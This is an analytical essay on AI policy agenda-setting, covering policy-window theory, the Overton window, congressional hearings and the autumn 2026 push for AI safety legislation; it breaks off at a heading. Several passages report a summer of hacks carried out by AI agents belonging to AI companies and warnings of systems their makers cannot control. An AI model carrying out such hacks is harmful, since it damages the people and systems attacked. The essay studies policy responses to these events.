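# Whether early approaches to policymakers can set the terms of the AI policy debate

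## The claim that early advocates set the terms

AI policy consists of the laws, standards, executive orders and voluntary commitments that governments use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. In 2016, no large jurisdiction had a law on general-purpose AI models. Legislators in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have since had to work out, more or less at once, what the technology is, what might be wrong with it, whom to ask and what to do. Companies, academics and advocacy groups have tried to reach these legislators while they were still deciding.

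Many of these people believe that whoever reaches policymakers first gains an advantage that latecomers cannot easily overcome. Researchers worried about catastrophe and critics of the technology industry agree on little else, but both hold this first-mover view, and the critics think that the companies got there first. The argument also appears in career advice. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives as one attraction of a government job that windows of opportunity "can open and close quickly" and an insider can act while they are open.

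### What it means to set the terms

A group can set the terms of a debate and still lose votes in it. Setting the terms means influencing how people name the problem, whom they treat as an expert, what a rule would cover and which remedies they discuss.

The way a problem is described often suggests a solution. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, give the example of disabled people's access to transport. Legislators who see it as a transport problem will buy special vans, while those who see it as a civil rights problem will refit the buses and the subway. Such a description is called a frame, and it makes some considerations weigh more than others. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a striking example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone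 who accepts that comparison will probably think of treaties and inspectors, while anyone who sees AI as a race with China will think of subsidies and export controls.

Legislators rarely know a new technology well, so it matters a good deal whom they invite to explain it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach chose early hearings because, as the political theorist Langdon Winner argued, choice is widest when a technology is new and narrows as investment and habits build up around it. Leach concludes that the industry supplied most of the witnesses and much of the senators' understanding. The head count should be used with caution, because Leach gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another, and classes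 the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry.

The evidence of borrowing is also mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat, which does look like borrowing. Leach gives another example of senators taking up an industry view, pairing an NVIDIA executive's remark that the AI genie is out of its bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senators bring their own frames to hearings, and a shared phrase is not enough to establish who used it first.

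Scope is perhaps more consequential. IBM's Christina Montgomery urged the same subcommittee to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Such a law would not apply to a model as such, however capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues based this scope on their understanding of what Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for, so in this case the official who commissioned the experts had set some of the terms before they began writing.

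At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They had come early and had the chair's attention, but he still didn't think their remedy was possible. (The Overton window is political analysts' term for the range of policies a politician can support without seeming extreme.) Leach blames a belief in technological inevitability. But Blumenthal, who compared the industry to a gold rush, may simply have been making a sound forecast about competitors.

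None of this matters until somebody takes up the subject. An agenda is the set of issues people are paying attention to. Perry and Uuk distinguish the system agenda, the issues that the public or particular communities are discussing, from the formal agenda, where proposals compete for decision-makers' limited time. AI reached the system agenda, especially in China, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the Senate hearings put it on a formal agenda.

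An early overture is an approach to policymakers made before an issue has settled definitions, parties or laws. It may be a briefing, a letter, testimony or draft text. Altman's testimony of May 2023 is an example. A trade association's comment on the latest amendment to a forty-year-old statute is not early in this sense, even if it is the first comment to arrive. Advocates can put an issue on the agenda while others decide how it is framed, which is one reason "influence" is too imprecise a word for what early advocates seek.

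### Four premises

The first-mover argument runs several claims together. Set out separately, they are:

1. Attention comes in short periods. Legislators take up a subject for a while and then turn to something else.
2. Influence is cheap while terms are unsettled. A memo can do what would later take a campaign.
3. Early terms persist. Later participants argue within them or pay heavily to change them.
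4. The gains exceed the costs of going early.

The claims about attention, cheapness and persistence imply at most that early effort has large and lasting effects. The conclusion that anyone should make that effort also depends on the claim about costs.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Attention might return so often that a group loses little by missing one round. Influence might be easy to gain in the early years only because the officials willing to listen at that stage have no power to act. Terms might be easy to set but lapse with the next election. Lasting terms might still not be worth setting, if the advocate chose a poor definition and cannot now get rid of it, or provoked an opponent who would otherwise have stayed out.

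The premises are also in some tension. The terms of debate must be easy to change for early advocates to set them with little effort, but hard to change afterwards for that influence to last. A serious version of the argument therefore has to explain what makes the terms harder to change after the early advocates arrive and before anyone else does. Short periods of attention also don't help the first mover if they recur, since each new period gives someone else a chance to replace the terms of the last.

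### Two statements of the case

In a 2019 essay, Perry and Uuk argued that researchers on AI risk had produced many ideas about what governments should do but very little about how governments come to adopt policies. They relied largely on the multiple streams framework, which grew out of the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy can change when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. In this framework, officials face ambiguity that more information does not resolve. In an example Perry and Uuk take from a later exponent of the framework, an official can learn exactly how AIDS spreads and still not know whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and reputation in promoting a proposal, supply the missing interpretation. Opportunities to do so are rare and easily lost. Bill Clinton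 made health reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but the opportunity ended when his administration failed to pass its bill. Perry and Uuk ask how many such opportunities people working on AI risk will get.

Perry and Uuk argue for approaching policymakers early because rival coalitions in a mature policy field hold established positions, and their members' fundamental values hardly change. Parts of AI risk policy had no such coalitions in 2019, so Perry and Uuk ask what advocates could do to shape the field "beforehand". They also suggest that advocates work on near-term AI problems and build a network among officials, which would give them the standing to raise larger dangers later or to keep harmful proposals from getting through.

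In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk say little about whether terms set early persist, and they leave open how much harm early advocacy might do. They think a catalogue of AI failures, compiled to attract attention, might backfire by stigmatising the technology too soon or prompting ineffective policies. One of the journal's referees wanted some test of their scheme, perhaps against known cases. They reply in the published review record that they are offering an essay to start a discussion and no empirical findings. That description is fair, as the essay is a good record of the argument in 2019 but provides very little evidence for it.

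Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, make the case more urgently, warning of a "closing window of opportunity". Charlotte Stix saw policymaking up close, as she was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI. She and Matthijs Maas argue that a young field is still flexible in how people frame its problems, which governance instruments they choose and design, and who sides with whom. It becomes less flexible as framings, public perceptions and stakeholders' interests "crystallize". It may then be subject to path dependence, in which an early choice persists because it gets harder to change as others build on it. This at least sketches the missing explanation of why the terms harden, which is that people acquire a stake in them. Stix and Maas also fear that a rival community could organise faster and establish a less beneficial framing. They thought talk of an AI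 arms race was already gaining ground.

Stix and Maas worry most that AI policy scholars will waste the years when policy is still flexible by discrediting each other. The field sometimes seemed to them divided between those who studied present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and those who studied the dangers of much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas warn that the two camps may "poison the well" if they treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum. Officials would then begin to see them as a set of interest groups rather than a body of experts with a coherent agenda. Stix and Maas propose a solution from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties support the same measure for different reasons and leave those reasons unresolved. For instance, both camps could back rules against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect voters now and the other to preserve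 society's capacity to make decisions later.

Stix and Maas's historical cases are better evidence for the value of unity than for the value of acting early. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, with two successes. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and scientists' opposition to missile defences prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the first attempt at international control of atomic weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The scientists who succeeded organised in the 1950s and 1960s, with a narrower goal and with contacts in government and among Soviet colleagues. They were arguably early on missile defence, which was itself new. In that sense, "early" means early in the life of a particular issue,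 and a technology that keeps producing new issues will give advocates many chances to be early.

Some people would prefer to wait because future AI systems and politics may differ too much from today's for present work to matter. Stix and Maas reply that this position does not appear to be common or deeply held, which does not address whether it is right. They also argue that current policies may stay useful for longer than the doubters assume, which is a better reply but only a conjecture. They are franker about the weaknesses of their own proposal, acknowledging that a community that agrees on one policy too quickly may cut short the discussion that would have led it to prefer another. They also acknowledge that the proposal assumes AI issues are urgent, which others could contest.

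By 2025 the argument had appeared in advice to Governor Newsom, in which Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." Their leading example was the internet, whose designers wrote protocols for a small, trusted community and left later users with the security problems. The example is instructive, but it concerns engineering. Machines must keep using a shared protocol to work together, but a senator can switch from saying "innovation" to saying "safety" without breaking anything.

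### What might persist

So it matters which "terms" the persistence premise is about, and public mood is one candidate. In an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of US voters at the 2026 midterms thought AI would do society more harm than good. Seven years earlier, Perry and Uuk had thought AI risk too remote and abstract to give a public much reason to form around it. NDTV Profit connects the rise in concern during 2026 with a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, neither of which came from an early briefing.

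The terms of a debate also include its official vocabulary, the words that statutes, agencies and hearings use to describe the subject. This vocabulary can differ between places even when the meaning is nearly the same. For example, the European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for what Americans call "foundation models".

Advocates may also influence legal or institutional form, meaning the duties, thresholds and offices that a government has created. These can disappear while the vocabulary stays. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, addressed foundation models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but five months later Bommasani and colleagues still organised their advice to California around the same class of models. An office or a threshold could just as conceivably survive long after the mood that produced it. A poll, a phrase in a speech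 and a clause in a statute are therefore evidence of three different achievements, and showing that one has lasted does not show whether the other two have.

### Chronology

- October 2016: The Obama White House publishes reports on the future of AI and on federal AI research.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- May 2023: A US Senate subcommittee holds its first "Oversight of AI" hearing.
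- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- September 2025: Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier AI developers.
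- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

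## How a policy window opens and closes

The belief that legislators take up a subject briefly and then drop it owes much to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon spent several years interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He wanted to explain why some ideas that specialists had discussed for years suddenly got a serious hearing, while others that were no worse never did. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently and only occasionally come together.

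### Three streams

Kingdon called these the problem, policy and politics streams. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff applies Kingdon's theory to AI and traces it to a model of organisations whose members are unsure what they want, only partly understand how the organisation works, and move in and out of decisions. He explains that governments are similar.

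The problem stream is the process by which people come to regard a condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. Many bad conditions are never regarded that way. Officials may notice one because a statistic changes, an existing programme is plainly failing, or a focusing event occurs. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. A plane crash fits this definition well, but a slow decline in graduate hiring does not, even though it may do more harm.

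Meanwhile, in what Kingdon called the policy stream, specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and think tanks write and criticise proposals, mostly out of public view. He compared this stream to a primeval soup, in which most ideas die out. The ideas that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must vote for them. Even a good idea usually takes a long time to become familiar to officials, a process Kingdon called "softening up".

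The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group activity and who holds office. An election can change it overnight, even if nobody has learned anything new about the problem.

A window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. Elections, annual budgets and expiring laws open windows on a timetable, while accidents open them unpredictably. A policy entrepreneur then has to join the streams, which Kingdon called coupling. For example, someone who has long wanted companies to report AI incidents can present a hack as a failure of reporting, produce a draft bill, and find a senator who needs something to propose. Here the solution existed before the problem it is supposed to solve, which Kingdon thought was common.

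The stream that changed also affects what officials look for. After an accident, they look for a remedy for that particular problem, while the winners of an election look for proposals that suit their campaign themes.

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. People may think they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little. They may fail to get anything passed and give up, as happened with Clinton's health bill. The event that caused the alarm may drop out of the news, or a sympathetic official may leave. Sometimes there is no workable proposal. The lack of a proposal is the only one of these that an advocate can do much about, which is presumably why people who rely on Kingdon so often recommend having a draft ready.

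### Seeing a window in advance

The main criticism of the theory is that windows are easy to identify only afterwards. If a law passes, a historian can always find a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood. If no law passes, the historian can say that the mood was wrong or the entrepreneur was clumsy. Because the theory is compatible with both outcomes, it doesn't predict either. The size of a window is also hard to judge until later. Advocates concerned about frontier AI saw one open after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and two years passed before Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged it "too small for the ambitions thrown at it."

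One reply is that researchers can measure the streams separately, before anyone knows the outcome. Nicole Herweg and other political scientists have rewritten the theory as a set of hypotheses for this purpose. A weaker reply is that Kingdon described the conditions that make change possible and never promised to say when it would happen. That is true, but it doesn't much help an advocate decide when to spend money.

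Forecasts can also test the theory. At the start of 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that attempts at legislation would fail before the November midterms, that there would be "a brief policy window right after", and that chaos would follow once the presidential primaries began. He was right about the months before the election, but he could have predicted those from the election calendar and some knowledge of Congress. A brief window after the midterms would support the theory, but by December 2026 it was too early to check that part of the forecast.

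### What federal agencies took up

Schiff counted what entered official documents while the AI agenda was still forming. He started with 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on its AI.gov website as key strategic documents, and removed a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 included executive orders, agency strategies, technical reports and international statements. Across about 2,300 pages, he tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions, frames, events and statistics in them. He also calculated each problem's share of the problems within each document, so that a long document on bias, for example, would not dominate the results.

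Schiff then sorted most of the tags into two approaches to technology policy. The traditional approach focuses on growth, security and skilled workers, and relies on experts. What he calls a transformative approach focuses on social aims and ethical risks, and gives the public a larger role. He put topics such as privacy, safety and trust in a hybrid category because agencies often discussed them as ways to get people to adopt AI.

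An ethical frame appeared in 57 documents, almost as many as the 59 with an innovation frame and far more than the 37 with a geopolitical one. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The problem agencies mentioned most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. Together with the workforce, technical performance and security, it accounted for 44 per cent of all the problems they mentioned. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment together accounted for about 16 per cent.

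The solutions were even more traditional. Four of them made up 53 per cent of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Although 46 documents mentioned the public, only 24 proposed concrete ways to engage it.

Schiff also found that nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in the documents were traditional ones. This is partly because he defined focusing events more loosely than Birkland did and counted five of his seven kinds as traditional, including technical advances and victories at games. Still, scandals over wrongful arrests and biased facial recognition, which come much closer to Birkland's definition, hardly appear.

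These results suggest that speaking early is not enough. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI early and very publicly, but the documents barely reflect their warnings. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, accounted for fewer than 63 of nearly 4,700 mentions of problems, too few for Schiff to include it in his list. Advocates of AI ethics had more influence, but mainly on introductions and mission statements. Schiff suggests that officials took up concerns that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and passed over those that would have required them to redistribute income or restrain innovation. He thought the policy window was still open for anyone who could turn an ethical concern into a workable proposal.

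The study has limits that affect this conclusion. Schiff did all the coding himself, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. The documents came mainly from the executive branch, and he did not study congressional hearings or lobbying. A count of mentions also cannot show who first got an idea into a document.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

For Congress, the autumn of 2026 is a better test because several people declared a policy window open or shut at the time.

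Prospects had looked poor since June, when OpenAI's Sam Altman toured Capitol Hill with a plan for federal oversight. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final product, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something that year.

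Then the problem stream changed. After a summer of hacks by AI agents, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic warned in early September that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. The warning went viral. Soon dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals, and one House Republican wanted a special session on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

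OpenAI published its own appeal on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and said that Congress should act before it adjourned. He wrote that the window was open "for now." His statement is close to a textbook case of coupling, because it joined a problem (AI was speeding up the development of more AI) to remedies (common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting) and a reason for politicians to vote for them (American leadership depends on public trust).

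OpenAI had an obvious interest here. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and to leave most open models alone. He preferred federal standards for independent assessors to state ones, at a time when AI companies were lobbying Congress about the patchwork of state laws. A bill passed in September would have come from a Republican Congress and a White House that wanted federal rules to override state laws, whereas a Democratic Congress was likely to be stricter. But Lehane was also asking for binding rules on his own company. He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, and encouraged other states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, which he called "reverse federalism." That is hard to explain as a simple attempt to get a weak law quickly. Still, people who announce that a policy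 window is open usually want others to act, so their announcement is poor evidence that it is open.

For a few days in September, bipartisan action on AI safety looked plausible. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But that same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

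A week after Lehane's statement, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut." Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame duck, the session between the election and the new Congress. He made an exception for his own proposal, which would require companies to maintain a "kill switch" for their AI systems. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

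Most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the election, and they disagreed about what to do. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, says that laboratories wanting to slow down can do it without the government's help, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, calls for immediate, decisive action. Yet Jeffries's party appeared ready to wait, since it expected to control at least one chamber in January. Members also hadn't settled whether a federal law should override state laws. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, were unsure whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

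Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This figure is hard to interpret because the question put AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and some of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who badly wants Congress to act on AI, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

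### Whether the window closed or moved

Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lawmakers already have several AI proposals to draw on. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a new agency is in place. Representative Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary, and not only the company, order a shutdown. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers.

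So in one sense the window had only moved. Legislators kept paying attention to AI after September, although they could have applauded the voluntary accord that technology executives signed with Trump that month and considered the matter dealt with. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus in November. In early December several bills and drafts were circulating, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quoted an advocate of mandatory audits who saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress."

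Herweg and her colleagues point out that an issue can get serious attention (an agenda window) when no bill can pass (there is no decision window). An agenda window was open in September, so Lehane was right that people were listening, but he was probably wrong that they could act. As far as anyone can tell, there was no decision window that month, since the president was against regulation and the Democrats had been inclined to wait since June.

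The September opportunity will not return in the same form. Alarm about dangerous systems opened that window, while an election opened the next one, and different people will decide what goes through it. The FRONTIER Act shows the difference. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, was reworking it in November and might go ahead without him. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The early draft was still the starting point, so the work on it was not wasted, but the election had changed its terms.

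Opponents of strict regulation see an opportunity in the same Congress. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the moment favours light-touch rules because any bill must survive a presidential veto. Wiblin's vote counts partly support this argument. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the president's desk, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to become law without his agreement. Democrats were also divided over procedure, with some of their incoming committee leaders lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

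The lame-duck session also looked promising for one AI subject, chip exports. When a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage hit the chipmaker Nvidia in November, members of both parties already had several bills restricting those exports and could attach them to the annual defence bill. This fits Kingdon's theory. Supporters of a general safety law had neither an agreed text nor a larger bill to attach it to.

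Lehane was talking about two deadlines, the end of the congressional session and the point at which AI capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them. Missing the first by passing a law in 2027 would do little harm, but that law might or might not meet the second, because nobody knows when it will come.

### Waiting for a shock

Some advocates put forward proposals that no current Congress would pass because they expect an AI disaster to make them possible eventually. Leicht criticised this strategy in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in March 2025. *Against Wake-Up Calls* begins with the Maginot Line. France took German rearmament seriously and finished its fortifications in 1938, but two years later the German army went round them through the Ardennes.

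Leicht has four objections. The first is that the shock may never come in a usable form. Safeguards may stop the small harms and leave only a very large one, near-misses rarely make the news, and job losses may build up too slowly for any month to stand out. Second, people may not recognise the shock as an AI problem. A cyberattack looks much the same whether or not the attackers used AI, and investigators may find out only after politicians have lost interest. Third, the shock may raise the wrong issue. A wave of unemployment would bring in unions and employers, and nobody would call the people who had spent years on AI safety. His fourth objection is that the first shock matters most, because by the second one everybody has a position, and drafts and laws already exist.

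The events of 2026 support Leicht only in part. Investigators traced the summer's hacks to AI agents within weeks, but the agents belonged to AI companies, which made the hacks much easier to trace than the criminal attacks he had in mind. The incidents were not catastrophes, but they still helped put AI safety before Congress. His worry about the wrong issue looks better founded, given how many voters were upset about data centres. The first shock does not seem to have been decisive, since ChatGPT prompted hearings in 2023 and legislators were more willing to consider strict measures three years later.

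A policy window may also open without an accident. Soon after the release of GPT-4, Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed the term "risk awareness moment". It refers to a point after which the people who matter for a given measure are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic action becomes possible, though not inevitable. A failure of an AI system could bring this about, but so could a book or a slow accumulation of worry. The concept fits September 2026 rather well, since a resignation did as much as any hack to alarm Congress. Guest also allows for different audiences to reach this point at different times, and by the end of 2026 some legislators had plainly reached it but the president had not.

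Guest doubts that such a moment would be enough. Governments may be unable to act in time, countries may not trust each other, and people who understand the dangers of powerful AI may also see its benefits and decide to take the risk. He suspects there would be little time to act, because an AI that could frighten everyone may not be far from one that could cause a catastrophe. The concept also has the weakness that critics find in Kingdon, which is that there is no agreed way to tell that drastic action has become possible until somebody takes it.

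A third view is that shocks will come and advocates should prepare for them. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, Sherman (writing as gabsherm) argues that Congress often legislates quickly after a crisis, using proposals and people it already has. After the 2008 financial collapse, negotiations over the bank rescue began from a three-page Treasury proposal that officials had drafted months before. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put older surveillance proposals into the PATRIOT Act. Sherman therefore advises advocates to get to know congressional staff, circulate very short proposals, and explain the problem in advance so that the explanation comes to mind in a crisis.

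Sherman presents this as a hypothesis to be tested. All of the cases ended in a law, so they cannot show how often a well-prepared proposal fails. The bank rescue is a mixed example because Congress greatly expanded the Treasury's text, and the Treasury then used much of the first money to buy shares in banks, although it had asked for the power to buy bad mortgage assets. All three proposals also came from inside government, as Sherman concedes, so an outside group with a good two-page memo is in a different position.

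Leicht recommends preparation, but he would spend the effort on finding out quickly when AI has caused a harm, and on alliances with unions and others whom an unexpected shock might bring to prominence. He rejects a plan that works only if the right disaster happens. September 2026 was a hard case for both of them. There was an alarm about the right subject, and there were drafts and sponsors in both parties. But Congress lacked time, a willing president and a majority that preferred a law now to a better one later, and no amount of preparation by advocates would have supplied these.

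In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes bringing outsiders in before the next attempt, through a bipartisan commission of public and private members that would work out what government's role should be. She cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. Those came after the shock, whereas the Solarium Commission had its recommendations ready before one. An AI commission might do the same, though Congress would first have to agree to set it up.

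## How proposals become politically acceptable

Kingdon's theory is about when a proposal can pass. Advocates usually turn to Joseph Overton to understand why politicians will defend some proposals in public and avoid others. Overton worked in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan.

### Overton's idea

Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line, from the least government control to the most. In the standard example, schooling, the state has no role in education at one end, and at the other it runs every school and forbids the alternatives. Only a short stretch of this line is politically safe at any time. A politician can support any policy in that stretch and expect to keep his seat, but if he supports one outside it, he risks losing to someone more cautious. After Overton died in 2003, his colleagues named this stretch the Overton window.

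On this account, politicians mostly find out where the Overton window is and stay inside it. Joseph Lehman, who developed the idea after Overton's death, thought an exceptional leader might champion a policy outside the window and win voters over, but that this was rare. Moving the window is a job for outsiders, who have no seats to lose and can spend years changing what voters think. Overton also used the idea to explain to donors what a think tank was for.

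Many proposals don't fit on the Overton window's single scale from less to more government control. Export controls on chips and audits of AI laboratories both increase government control, but a senator who mainly wants to beat China may support the first and oppose the second. The idea also makes it easy to argue in a circle. If the only evidence that a proposal lies outside the window is that politicians avoid it, the window cannot explain why they avoid it.

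Politicians may also be wrong about where the window is. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that those in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. An accurate poll might therefore free a legislator to support a proposal even if no voter had changed his mind. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that many people first choose a politician and then adopt his policies, which is nearly the reverse of what Overton described.

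Overton applied the term to policies, but people in the AI debate use it more loosely. Holly Elmore organises PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Her *Overton window shift amnesia* defines the window as the range of thinkable thoughts in a society. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the term to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. A senator can say that AI might kill everyone and then vote against every bill on the subject, so a change in what politicians will say is weak evidence of a change in what they will support.

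An Overton window is also different from a policy window. Screening synthetic DNA orders, to stop people buying the parts of a dangerous virus, was respectable enough for the Trump administration to mention it in its AI Action Plan, but it is still not mandatory, as Segerie (2026) complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. In a crisis, the opportunity to act can come before respectability, as it did when the Treasury bought bank shares in the autumn of 2008. A Republican administration would have found that very hard to defend in the spring.

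### Repetition

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that policymakers rarely act on a worry until they have heard it from several people who don't seem to be working together, but that funders treat the second and third of these people as redundant. He cites research by Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which a ten-minute conversation on a voter's doorstep shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He reasons that if the best kind of persuasion does so little, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing.

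That may be a good reason not to rely on one meeting, but it doesn't show that the fifth meeting achieves more than the first. Psychologists have better evidence. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that students rated statements they had encountered before as more likely to be true, whether the statements were true or false. Familiarity may help a policy proposal in the same way, although the study didn't test statements that people were lobbying against.

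The gains from repetition can also disappear. Within months of ChatGPT's release, a summary on the technology site OODA Loop said that the Overton window on AI risk had shifted and that an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point." Advocates kept repeating their arguments, but by mid-2025 the dominant concern in Congress was the race with China, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

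### Endorsement

Who endorses a proposal can matter more than how often people hear it. In March 2012 Public Policy Polling found that 39 per cent of Black voters in Maryland planned to vote for the state's same-sex marriage law. President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in early May, and later that month the firm found that 55 per cent planned to vote for the law. This was one firm's polling in one state, but opinion on such subjects rarely moves so far in two months.

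Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning alarmed Congress in September 2026, had endorsements of this kind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

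Warnings from executives are persuasive partly because they seem to go against the executives' own interests. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, doubt that they do, suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that a slowdown might help them financially. President Trump was also unconvinced by the executives, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." An endorser has to be someone the particular audience trusts. For Democrats in Congress, a better sign of respectability may be that the Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, discussed the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. The Center is an established think tank with close ties to the party.

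### Extreme demands

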